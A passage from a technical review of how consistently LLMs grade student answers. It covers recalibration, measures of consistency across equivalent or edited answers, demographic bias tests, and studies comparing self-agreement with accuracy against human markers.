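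*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked artificial answers to science questions against ten-item checklists. For the 180 answers with usable output, Zhu computed KR-20, a coefficient that measures how similarly the checklist items rank the answers. It does not measure repeat consistency or similar-answer consistency. KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality.

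The near-tie between Haiku and the error-free verdicts was partly luck. If Haiku's errors had been independent, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470. Instead they clustered within answers, and several mistakes in the same direction on one answer look like a real difference between that answer and the others. Some patterns of error can therefore raise a reliability coefficient.

### Equal treatment

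Consistency can be valuable even without accuracy, partly because students who give equivalent answers should get equal treatment. *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (2025) makes this case for automated grading. The human graders in its data agreed with each other 80% of the time, while a program applies the same criteria to everyone and uses no information about a student except the response. But the same program can still give equivalent answers different scores, for example by grading full sentences more generously than notes such as "CO2 in, O2 out".

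Ben-David and colleagues argue more carefully that a single decision can be right or wrong, but is fair or unfair only in comparison with other decisions. In their example, a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction from a similar institution. This may show only that the first university made a mistake. The applicant has a better claim of unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades. Similarly, a student who got a 1 has evidence of unfair treatment if a classmate got a 2 for an equivalent answer, even if nobody knows which score was right.

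Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that treating similar people similarly is at best necessary for fairness, not sufficient. In one of his examples, a system recommends that a college reject every applicant. In another, the creators of a system that scores people's risk of reoffending raise everyone's score by the same large amount. Both systems treat similar people similarly, yet everyone affected can reasonably complain. Fleisher rejects the reply that these systems are unjust or harmful rather than unfair, partly because a rejected applicant who called the treatment unfair would seem to be using the word correctly.

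Ben-David and colleagues would presumably call a uniform increase wrong rather than unfair. In grading, the choice of word matters less than how the school uses the marks. Taking one point off every essay does no harm if the school only ranks them, because the order stays the same. But if the pass mark is fixed, some students who should have passed will fail, even though every essay lost the same amount.

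Even for ranking, equal scores within one group of similar answers aren't enough. Grader A gave a 2 to ten answers worth 1. If it also gives a 2 to answers worth 2, the students who did better rank no higher than those ten.

### Can recalibration fix a consistent error?

The other argument for consistency is that a school can correct a grader's scores if they are always wrong in the same way. Subtracting a point from each of A's scores in the table reduces its error from 1 to 0. B's scores have no bias to remove, so adding or subtracting a constant can't improve them. After correction, A is the better grader, provided it is one point too generous with all answers, not just these ten.

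Suppose a grader marks essays out of 20 and gives every essay one point too few. Adding a point fixes every score, and a teacher could discover the gap by marking only a few essays. On a two-point question, the same fix can fail. A grader that is one point too harsh gives a 0 to answers worth 1, and also to answers worth 0, because it can't go any lower. Adding a point then gives the answers worth 0 a point they didn't earn.

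Other errors can't be fixed by rescaling. Suppose a grader awards points for naming the two gases and ignores their direction. It gives 2 points to both the model answer and the swapped answer, which deserves 0, and it can do this with perfect consistency across paraphrases of each. Rescaling replaces each old score with a new one, so two answers that both got a 2 still tie afterwards. If half the class wrote each answer, the mean squared error is 2. The rescaling that reduces it most turns every 2 into a 1, which halves the error to 1 but makes every student's score wrong.

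For a whole class, then, mean squared error has three parts: the square of the overall average error, the variance of the average errors of different groups of similar answers, and the average variance of scores within a group. Shifting every score by the same amount can remove only the first part, and perfect consistency on similar answers removes only the third. The gas-naming grader's error is 0 on one group and 2 on the other, so the first two parts are each 1, and the second remains after the best shift. A rescaling that adjusts high and low scores differently can sometimes reduce the second part, but it can't give different scores to answers that the grader scored the same.

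Haiku's errors in Zhu's study were partly of this kind. It credited 10.4% of the points that answers lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those they contained, so its totals were 0.46 points out of 10 too high on average. Subtracting 0.46 from every total would penalise complete answers, which had no missing points for Haiku to credit. At these rates, an answer with two of the ten points would gain about 0.8 on average, so a better rescaling would cut low scores by more than high ones. Rescaling still couldn't correct individual cases. One answer about refrigerators got a point for an expansion valve it never mentioned, and ended up with the same total as an answer that actually made six points. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those items might help more than adjusting the totals.

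Sunkavalli tested recalibration directly, on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, which is marked from 0 to 1000. The 12 models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores, for Llama 3.3 70B, to 189 below, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's root mean squared error was 243 points. By the decomposition, removing its average error would leave √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points. The same correction would reduce Llama's error only from 183 to about 181. Sonnet, the harshest model, would then be closer to the human scores than Llama, the most lenient.

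Sunkavalli also estimated each model's correction from some essays and tested it on others. With no correction, the error averaged 191 points across the models. Shifting each model's scores by a fixed amount reduced the error to 167 when the shift was based on 10 human-marked essays, and to 160 when it was based on 100. Stretching or compressing the scale as well reduced it to 154. Some of the remaining error may be in the human scores, since the data include only one score per essay and no record of who marked it. Random variation between runs can't explain much of the remaining error, because it made up only about 8% of the total variance in scores.

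Shifting the scores greatly reduced pass/fail errors but didn't eliminate them. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays when the human score would have passed them. A shift based on 100 essays cut this to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got a different result from the human score. A single shift can also be inadequate because a grader's harshness changes with essay quality, as it did on at least two of the four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli checked.

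A correction may also stop working after a model update. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had. If a school had switched versions and kept its old correction, its students would have appeared to get much worse at writing. Recalibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays removed the drop on average, though the result for any one sample of essays was typically off by about 7 points.

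## How consistency across similar answers is measured

To measure similar-answer consistency, researchers need a set of answers that deserve the same score and the grader's score for each. The answers are harder to get than the scores, because someone other than the grader has to establish that the answers are equivalent. Researchers can either sort real answers into groups that meet the same rubric criteria, or edit one answer in ways that shouldn't affect its score.

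### Grouping real answers

Suppose a teacher has 100 answers to the photosynthesis question. Two markers independently record which of the two points each answer earns. This gives up to four groups: both gases right, only carbon dioxide right, only oxygen right, and neither right. Answers with one gas right all deserve 1 point, but they stay in two groups because they meet different criteria. The LLM then scores each answer in a separate request, without seeing the groups, and the researcher compares the scores within each group.

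The researcher uses the markers' agreement to check that answers are equivalent. If the markers disagree about an answer, such as the one about "the air we breathe out", the researcher has to leave it out because its group is unclear. Excluding ambiguous answers probably makes the grader look a little more consistent than it is, since an LLM's scores are likely to vary most on them.

Few existing data sets record which criteria each answer meets, but SciEntsBank comes fairly close. Experts labelled each of its answers as correct, partially correct or incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the domain (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*). The "correct" answers to a question should all include everything in the reference answer, so they can be grouped as similar. Partially correct answers can't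 be grouped this way, because one student may have left out the cause and another the effect.

Cong and colleagues ran 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on SciEntsBank and a similar data set. The models made more mistakes on answers whose embeddings were far from those of other answers, so students may lose marks for unusual wording. But an answer can also be unusual because it is partly wrong, and the study measured accuracy on each answer rather than how consistently the models graded answers in the "correct" group.

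Software can group answers when there are too many for markers to group. *Evaluating Consistencies in LLM responses through a Semantic Clustering of Question Answering* (2024) used a small language model, DeBERTa, to group an LLM's own answers to a question, putting two together if each implied the other. Matta and colleagues, who used an LLM to group answers, warn that it can split answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that don't. They cite audits that found about 94% accuracy on short factual questions.

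In a grading test, wrongly merging the model answer ("The plant takes in carbon dioxide and gives off oxygen") with the swapped answer would make a good grader look inconsistent. But wrongly splitting the model answer from "CO2 in, O2 out" would remove a pair especially likely to expose an inconsistent grader.

If students haven't written enough equivalent answers, an LLM can write more. In *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026), an LLM wrote five answers at a time for full, partial or no credit, in the style of a high school student under time pressure. The answers could differ in wording or in details that didn't affect correctness. An LLM judge checked them against the relevant part of the rubric. The partial-credit answers have the same weakness as SciEntsBank's, since they can be incomplete in different ways.

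### Editing answers

The editing design borrows from metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they don't know the right output for an input. They change the input and check how the output changes. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a catalogue of 191 rules for such checks on language tasks. One rule is that paraphrasing the input shouldn't change the output. For a grader, the usual edits are paraphrases, typing errors, synonyms, padding and a different student name, and the rule is that the score shouldn't change.

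Whether an edit is harmless depends on the rubric. Typing errors shouldn't affect a biology score, but they may reasonably affect a spelling score. *SANE* (2026), a system that writes tests for LLM judges, gives the example of adding relevant detail to a text. That should lower a concision score but raise a coverage score if the detail was missing.

Edits can also change the meaning by accident. Tran (2026) measured how often this happens with *perturber*, a library of 68 text edits, by having Llama 3.3 70B judge whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs meant the same thing. The texts were short general-purpose examples, not student answers. Changes to layout and added blank space or quotation marks always kept the meaning, but word-level edits, which include typing errors and synonyms, kept it in only 74% of cases.

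If that rate held for student answers, about a quarter of word-level edits would change the meaning, and even a perfect grader could rightly score many of those answers differently. Researchers therefore have to check the edited answers before counting score changes. The most direct check is to have a human marker apply the rubric to both versions without knowing which is the original. Tran also measured how much of each text had changed, because a judgment of "same meaning" is weak evidence if the edit barely altered the text.

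Changing only the student's name is easier to check. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) used an LLM to replace names and gendered words in application essays, letters and résumés with placeholders. A different model checked the replacements, and an ordinary program confirmed that restoring the original words reproduced each document exactly.

### Separating wording from chance

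A score that changes after an edit might also have changed if the original answer had been graded again. In the earlier temperature example, an answer had a 0.7 chance of scoring 2 and a 0.3 chance of scoring 1, so two gradings of it differ 42% of the time. If a researcher paraphrases such answers, grades each version once and finds that 42% of the scores change, the paraphrasing may have had no effect.

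Grading each version several times solves this problem. Let p(s) be the probability that the original gets score s, and q(s) the probability that the edited version does. One grading of each gives the same score with probability Σ p(s)q(s), while two gradings of the original match with probability Σ p(s)². Subtracting the average repeat disagreement of the two versions from the disagreement between them leaves:

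disagreement due to wording = ½ Σ (p(s) − q(s))²

The effect of an edit can be measured by how much more often the original and edited answers get different scores than repeat gradings of the same answer do. This difference is zero only if the edit leaves the probability of every score unchanged. Suppose a grader gives the original a 2 with probability 0.7 and the edited version a 2 with probability 0.45, and otherwise gives a 1. The two versions then get different scores 52% of the time. Repeat gradings differ 42% of the time for the original and 49.5% for the edited version, or about 46% on average, so the change in wording accounts for only about 6 of the 52 percentage points. The effect is easier to see in the average scores over many runs, which would be 1.7 for the original and 1.45 for the edited version.

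Chance can account for much of the change in scores. In Alexander's study, AI writers revised their data science projects, and 51% of the score changes in the third round were smaller than the amount the grader's scores varied when it graded the same work three times. The figure was 29% for GPT-6 Sol and 76% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These revisions were meant to improve the work, unlike the edits in a consistency test, but any before-and-after comparison has the same problem.

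Repeat runs are still needed when the temperature is set to 0. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a model labelled Flash-Lite reproduced every score in five runs at temperature 0 on one computer science exam, but did not do so on a second exam. The repeat runs should therefore use the same questions as the wording test.

The same model version also needs to grade both versions of an answer. Sunkavalli lost access to one model version partway through a study and recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays to detect changes. In that study, rescoring a set of 20 detected four of the five shifts between model versions. Each version of an answer should also be graded in a separate conversation, because *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that earlier grades in a conversation can affect later ones.

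### Pair agreement, pair difference and flip rate

Suppose a grader scores three groups of four equivalent answers on a scale from 0 to 2, with these invented results:

| Group | Scores | Matching pairs | Sum of gaps between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| C | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 3 of 6 | 6 |

Within-group pair agreement is the share of same-group pairs in which both answers get the same score. Here it is 12 of 18, or 67%. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) describes the same kind of count as a measure of individual fairness.

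Mean pair difference is the average gap in points between two answers from the same group, here 9/18, or 0.5. Pair agreement treats B and C alike, but mean pair difference is larger for C because its odd score is two points from the others, while the odd score in B is only one point away.

Some pairs would match even if the grader ignored the groups. The 12 answers form 66 pairs, of which 15 are pairs of 2s, 3 are pairs of 1s and 3 are pairs of 0s, so 21 match, or 32%. Correcting for this baseline as kappa does gives (0.667 − 0.318) / (1 − 0.318), or about 0.51. A value of 0 would mean that equivalent answers match no more often than any two answers do. If a grader gives every answer a 1, both rates are 100% and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined, so its perfect agreement doesn't count as consistency.

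Flip rate is the share of edited answers whose score differs from the original's. Suppose the first score in each row is for a student's original answer and the other three are for edited versions. Two of the nine edits change the score, so the flip rate is 22%. If the original in C were instead the version that got a 2, all three edits in that group would change the score, and the flip rate would be 4 of 9, or 44%. The average over every possible choice of original is 33%, which is also the share of within-group pairs whose scores differ.

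Authors have defined other rates with similar names. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which tests how LLMs answer reworded questions, uses a "mismatch rate" that compares the answer to the original question with the most common answer across its paraphrases. Its "non-determinism rate" is the share of paraphrase sets that produce more than one answer. Applied to the 12 scores above, with the first in each row as the original and counting whole groups for the last measure, these definitions give very different results:

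| Measure of inconsistency | Result |
|---|---|
| Originals that differ from the most common score of their edits | 0% |
| Edits that change the original's score | 22% |
| Within-group pairs that don't match | 33% |
| Groups with more than one score | 67% |

The last measure also tends to rise as researchers add more versions of each answer, because each new version could receive a different score. An inconsistency figure is therefore hard to interpret without its definition and, for this measure, the number of versions of each answer.

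### The nearest-neighbour score

All these measures need groups or edited versions. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced a measure that needs only a distance between cases, and used it on data such as records of bank customers. For each case, it finds the k most similar cases and compares their outcomes. The usual formula today, as in the fairness software AIF360, is:

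consistency = 1 − average of |y − average outcome of the k nearest neighbours|

Here y is the outcome for one case, and the outer average covers all cases. Zemel and colleagues' printed formula adds up the neighbours' outcomes but doesn't divide by k inside the bars. With three neighbours and an outcome of 1 for everyone, it gives a consistency score of 1/3 instead of 1.

*iFair* (2018) corrected what it called a minor bug in another way, by averaging the gaps between a case and each neighbour. The two corrections agree when outcomes are only 0 or 1, but they can differ on a longer scale. For example, if an answer gets a 1 and its two neighbours get a 0 and a 2, the average gap in *iFair* is 1. AIF360 compares the answer with the neighbours' average, which is also 1, so the gap is 0.

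For the 12 scores above, a researcher could treat the other three answers in each group as each answer's neighbours and divide all scores by 2 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. Both corrected formulas then give 0.75. This is 1 minus the mean pair difference, which is 0.25 on the new scale (0.5 points on the original).

The nearest-neighbour score is much less useful if it uses embeddings to find the neighbours. The swapped answer would probably be the model answer's nearest neighbour, so a grader that correctly gave the swapped answer 0 and the model answer 2 would score worse for consistency. A grader that ignored the direction of the gases and gave both answers 2 would score better. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) notes one published concern about this dependence on the distance measure and another that averaging can hide unfair treatment of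 individuals.

### Tests with edited answers

In their January 2026 study, Deng and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy on SciEntsBank before and after several kinds of edit. Paraphrases, added hyphens and unusual characters had little effect on accuracy or slightly improved it. Typing errors, simulated scanning errors and filler words reduced it, though less than the synonym edits discussed earlier, some of which changed the meaning.

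The results for each kind of edit are accuracy, kappa and a correlation. These summarize the whole set, so they don't show how many individual answers changed score, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives an example from a small model that was answering multiple-choice questions rather than grading. Scoring reworded versions of the answer options turned 149 right answers wrong and 102 wrong answers right. About 10% of the answers changed, but accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points. In Spanish, 250 answers changed and accuracy barely moved.

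So the small effect of paraphrasing in the study by Deng and colleagues doesn't show that individual scores were stable, and another of their experiments suggests that many weren't, even without edits. They graded each answer ten times using five possible labels, and only 54% of answers reached the strictest threshold of 95% agreement. With ten runs, that threshold requires all ten labels to match, so nearly half the answers received more than one label. This measures repeat consistency, and Deng and colleagues don't use it to correct the results for edited answers.

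Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, rescored altered versions of 545 test responses from 318 students. The test describes difficult situations at work or in study groups, such as a dispute between project leaders, and asks what people should do. GPT-5-series models identify features of each response, and a statistical model fitted to human ratings turns those features into a score from 1 to 5, so the system isn't quite an LLM grader in the usual sense. The test isn't meant to measure writing quality, so spelling and vocabulary shouldn't affect the score.

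The average score was 3.11 before any changes. These were the averages after some of the edits:

| Edit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Add a restatement of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Repeat the whole response | 2.82 |
| Randomly alter 10% of characters | 3.21 |
| Randomly alter 30% of characters | 2.98 |
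| Randomly alter 40% of characters | 2.24 |
| Rewrite at about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |

The system's average stayed stable even when 30% of the characters were altered, which leaves text barely legible. The fall at 40% doesn't necessarily show inconsistency, because a reader may no longer be able to tell what the student meant. The stock phrase is also an imperfect test of harmless padding, since Walsh and Ivan say it adds some meaningful content.

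Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite responses for reading level and instructed it to keep the meaning, but they don't describe a separate check that the meaning stayed the same. They give one example in which a response and its much simpler rewrite both scored 4.6. Otherwise they report average scores and effect sizes, so the share of students whose scores changed is unknown. They also don't report rescoring the unaltered responses, which would have shown how much scores vary by chance. The small rise in scores after altering 10% of characters may be chance variation, because random typing errors are unlikely to improve an answer.

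Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, found that writing style affected grades much more for essays than for mathematics or programming. They wrote 60 answers across the three subjects and made versions of each with grammar errors, informal language and non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore writing style. Llama took an average of 1.90 points off informal essays, and Qwen took off 1.20. The average losses in mathematics and programming were 0.40 points or less in the results they list.

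Jadhav and colleagues report average changes rather than flip rates, but some flip rates can be worked out. Each condition had 20 pairs of whole-number scores, and the effect size for informal essays graded by Llama was 4.25. If this is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, as is common for paired scores, only two patterns fit. Either 19 essays lost two points and one lost nothing, or 16 lost two points, three lost one and one lost three. In either case, at least 19 of the 20 scores changed. For grammar errors, the same reasoning gives 12 changed scores out of 20 for Llama and 6 out of 20 for Qwen.

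An individual score can change a lot even when the average change is small. Llama's scores for informal mathematics answers fell by 0.35 points on average, which was not statistically significant, but the effect size implies that at least one answer's score changed by two points or more.

Jadhav and colleagues tried to keep the content the same in each version, but the study's weakness is that they don't describe having anyone else confirm this. Some of the informal essays may have lost precision as well as formality. The researchers also graded each version only once, at a temperature of 0 or close to it, but losses on nearly every essay are unlikely to be due to chance.

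### Identical work, different students

Researchers can avoid having to judge whether two answers are equivalent by keeping the answer the same and changing only the description of the student. This tests whether irrelevant information affects the score, rather than whether wording does. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, gave ChatGPT a third-grader's story about astronauts and asked for a score from 0 to 2 for spelling, grammar and punctuation. The story scored 1 when the prompt said a "White" student in Mrs. Jones' class had written it, and 0 when it said a "Black" student had. The feedback mentioned "several" errors for the White student and "numerous" errors for the Black student.

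Unlike most of the edit studies, Hardy reports the change in an individual score. But the example is a single pair of prompts, each run once in May 2024 on ChatGPT's default model at the time. If ChatGPT had been equally likely to give this story a 0 or a 1 under either description, the White student would have scored higher a quarter of the time. Hardy uses the example to illustrate how easily bias can appear, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

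Another of Hardy's experiments, which didn't involve grading, handles chance better. Khanmigo, an AI assistant for teachers, wrote education plans for an imaginary third-grader described as Black, Hispanic or White. It returned the same plan when given the same prompt, so Hardy added extra spaces to the prompt to get different plans without changing its meaning. Of the 69 plans analysed, 81% of those for White students included small-group or individual teaching, compared with 43% for Hispanic students and 28% for Black students.

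The evidence from other studies is mixed. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes a study by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently depending on the student's race, social class and school. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable effect of applicants' names in 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Their method detected artificial differences of known size that they had planted in the data, which makes the lack of a reliable effect more informative than it would be without that check. However, the result may not carry over to grading.

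Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models nearly always detected an obvious test, and rated two applications as tied whenever their content was identical. A researcher who puts both versions of a student's work in one prompt could therefore get equal scores from a model that would score them differently in practice.

### Contrast pairs as a test

A grader that gives every answer a 1 gets a perfect result on all the tests described so far, and only the correction for baseline agreement indicates a problem. The earlier grader that checks only for the names of the two gases is harder to detect, because it gives sensible scores to many ordinary answers.

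Contrast pairs expose both. In this invented example, four graders score the model answer, the paraphrase "CO2 in, O2 out" and the swapped answer:

| Grader | Model answer | Paraphrase | Swapped answer | Paraphrase test | Contrast test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer a 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Looks for the names of the gases | 2 | 2 | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Takes a point off for notes | 2 | 1 | 0 | Fail | Pass |
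| Follows the rubric | 2 | 2 | 0 | Pass | Pass |

The simplest measure is the share of contrast pairs in which the better answer scores higher, with ties counted as failures. A grader that picked scores of 0, 1 or 2 at random would succeed a third of the time. The same grader and prompt must score both the contrast pairs and the equivalent answers. Otherwise a developer could change the prompt to make the grader less sensitive to wording, report a lower flip rate, and not notice that the grader had also stopped detecting real mistakes.

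Edits that fail the equivalence check can supply some of these pairs. When a synonym changes an answer's meaning, a marker can score the new version, and if the two versions deserve different scores, they become a contrast pair. The earlier answers about a motor and an alarm are such a pair, and Qwen 2.5 72B passed that test.

Some studies include a cruder test of whether the grader responds to real differences. Walsh and Ivan matched responses with the wrong questions, and the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.38 when the new question tested the same skill and to 1.69 when it tested a different one. Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with the single word "solution", and Qwen marked 9.6% of these as correct or partially correct. In one case it credited the student with an explanation about concentration that was not in the answer.

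These tests can identify a grader whose scores barely depend on the answers, but they don't show whether it detects small differences that matter. A grader could reject every off-topic response and still give the swapped answer 2 points.

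## Whether consistent graders are accurate: the experiments

In most experiments that compare consistency with accuracy, researchers give a model the same answer several times, or give it to several models, and check whether the scores match. They don't use equivalent or edited answers, so the results are only weak evidence of how graders treat similar answers. Poor repeat consistency limits how consistently a grader can score similar answers, but good repeat consistency doesn't show that it treats them alike. Agreement between models doesn't show this either, since five models could all take a point off an answer written as notes, such as "CO2 in, O2 out".

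The experiments can show whether these more easily measured kinds of consistency go with accuracy. A school choosing between two models wants to know whether the more consistent one is also more accurate. Once it has a grader, it wants to know which scores to check, and whether scores that change from run to run are more often wrong. So far, repeat consistency has been a poor guide for choosing between good models but a fairly good one for deciding which scores to check.

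### Four models on mathematics conversations

The clearest comparison comes from Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, used items in which a high school student answers a multiple-choice question in algebra or geometry and then explains the choice to an AI assistant in a short chat. The student usually writes two or three replies. The rubric has two or three criteria, each of which the student either meets or doesn't.

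Frohn sampled 300 chats for each of three items, or 900 in all. Three trained raters judged every criterion, and their majority verdicts gave 2,100 reference scores. The raters' agreement varied by criterion, with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of scores, ranging from 0.66 to 0.91.

Four models then judged each criterion up to seven times at temperature 1. Their reasoning, the working that some models generate before replying, was off or at its lowest setting. Here are the kappas:

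| Model | With itself, seven runs | With humans, one run | With humans, majority of seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.887 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.903 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.942 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.966 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

Frohn also computed self-agreement for three and five runs, and the full range was 0.886 to 0.969. Of the four models, the two most self-consistent, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, agreed less with the human raters than the other two did. A school that chose the model with the highest self-agreement would have picked Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked third on accuracy.

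These results don't show that consistency harms accuracy. With only four models, an order like this could easily arise by chance, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly when all the reasoning settings were pooled. The order also changed with the setting. With low reasoning, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.760 while Nano and Mini fell to about 0.70, and with medium reasoning Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.782. Frohn measured self-agreement only at the lowest setting, so we don't know whether self-agreement changed too.

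Temperature 0, the setting people usually choose for consistency, lowered the agreement with human raters to 0.564 for Nano and 0.668 for Mini. The two larger models barely changed. If a model wrote its score first, a majority vote over many runs at temperature 1 would approach the score it gives at temperature 0, but the majority vote of seven Nano runs had a much higher agreement of 0.761. The models' replies averaged 40 to 51 tokens, so they may have written some reasons before the score. Always choosing the most likely token might then have led Nano into worse reasoning.

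### More comparisons between models

Zhao and Li found a similar mismatch on 996 science answers from SciEntsBank, although the differences were small. They tested three models, without identifying the versions, and DeepSeek was the most consistent. It repeated its exact scores twice as often as GPT, which did so only 36% of the time despite an intraclass correlation of 0.977.

Zhao and Li measured accuracy against the data set's own labels, without collecting new human ratings. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. AUC was 0.909 for GPT, 0.900 for DeepSeek and 0.872 for Qianwen. With a pass mark of 3 out of 4, the models' kappas with the labels were 0.589, 0.583 and 0.494, respectively.

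GPT's lead over DeepSeek is too small to mean much, and averaging over three runs removed some of GPT's noise. By Spearman's attenuation formula, using a single run would lower GPT's correlation with the labels from 0.63 to about 0.61, and DeepSeek's from 0.60 to 0.59. So GPT would probably be about as accurate as DeepSeek even on one run, although it repeated its scores only half as often.

Qianwen's scores were slightly more consistent across repeated runs than GPT's, but it was the least accurate of the three. It was also the strictest, failing half of the answers labelled correct, compared with 31% for GPT. Strictness can't fully explain its low accuracy, because subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't change the AUC.

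The choice of model also depends on which mistakes matter. Answers that contradicted the reference answer received an average of 1.48 points out of 4 from GPT and 1.10 from DeepSeek. A teacher worried about giving credit to answers like the swapped one ("The plant takes in oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide") might therefore prefer DeepSeek, despite GPT's higher AUC.

*On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (Xue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on questions from a science test and from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a public collection of scored student writing. As Frohn and AlGhamdi describe the study, the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen 3 model, and each scored every response five times at each of two temperatures. Repeated scores were generally almost perfectly consistent, but this consistency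 was not associated with accuracy.

One reason may be that the models hardly differed in repeat consistency. If every model repeats nearly all its scores, we can learn little else from the small differences between them. There was at least one exception. AlGhamdi quotes a Fleiss' kappa for Claude of 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1.

Repeat consistency varied much more in a study of medical students' exams at Sorbonne University. Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, had three doctors grade 902 answers to 12 questions on liver and digestive disease, with possible scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The doctors' majority score was the reference. Six models then graded the answers, and the study gives repeat figures for four of them. All the figures below are quadratic weighted kappas:

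| Model | With itself | With the doctors, first run | With the doctors, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o3 (presumably OpenAI's o3) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Pro | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Of the four models, the most consistent was also the most accurate, and the least consistent, Mistral Pro, was the least accurate. It would have been right to reject Mistral Pro because it couldn't repeat its own scores. But GPT-4o3 and GPT-5 had the same self-agreement and different accuracy, so the repeat test couldn't have shown which of them was more accurate.

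The doctors' grades show the same thing. Each doctor graded everything again at least three months later. The least consistent doctor had a kappa of 0.85 between the two gradings but agreed best with the majority, at 0.97. The most consistent doctor had a kappa of 0.98 between gradings and 0.95 with the majority. Each doctor's own scores count towards the majority, which raises all three doctors' agreement with it.

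### How much of the error repeats

The square-root limit from classical test theory can roughly separate repeated errors from random ones. Dividing a model's agreement with human markers by the square root of its self-agreement estimates what that agreement would be if its grades did not vary between runs. The results are approximate because this calculation treats kappas as correlations.

For Gemini 3 Flash in Frohn's study, agreement with the human raters would rise only from 0.71 to about 0.73. For GPT-5 in the medical study, it would rise from 0.78 to about 0.85. In both cases, most of the disagreement comes from errors that stay the same between runs, which could be in the model's scores, the human scores, or both.

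Mistral Pro's average agreement with the doctors, by contrast, was about 0.60, the highest that its self-agreement of 0.36 allows. If these figures are exact, nearly all its errors were random and an average over many runs would be extremely accurate. That's hard to believe from two runs and 12 questions, particularly since each prompt contained many students' answers, so the errors may not have been independent. Still, averaging would probably have helped Mistral Pro more than GPT-5.

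AlGhamdi's study of handwritten computer graphics exams shows repeated error more directly, because Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same 15 papers twice and the teacher graded them too. The two runs differed by an average of 0.78 marks out of 20, while the first run differed from the teacher by an average of 1.45. Claude's marks were also higher than the teacher's overall, by an average of 1.18 in the first run and about 1.36 in the second. Comparing the two runs would reveal almost none of this excess, since their averages were only 0.18 marks apart.

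The results by type of question are less tidy. This table gives the intraclass correlation between the two runs, and the model's quadratic weighted kappa with the teacher on a separate set of 20 papers:

| Question type | Between two runs | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Evaluation | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Analysis | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Short written answer | 0.78 | 0.73 |
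| Drawing | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Multiple choice ranked first on both measures, as expected, since the model only has to see which option the student chose. The other four question types ranked in exactly opposite orders on the two measures. I wouldn't read much into this reversal, because the figure for drawings comes from only 15 ratings and has a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.80. The teacher was also the only human marker, and revised some grades on the 20 papers after comparing them with the model's.

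Two of the analysis questions, both about screen refresh rates, show an error that a model can repeat. The kappas between the model and the teacher on these questions were only 0.26 and 0.15. The rubric required students to respond to a friend's misleading advice, but the model tended to give marks for correct definitions of hertz and frames per second that didn't address the advice. The invented grader that looks only for the names of the gases makes the same kind of mistake.

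### When majority voting helps

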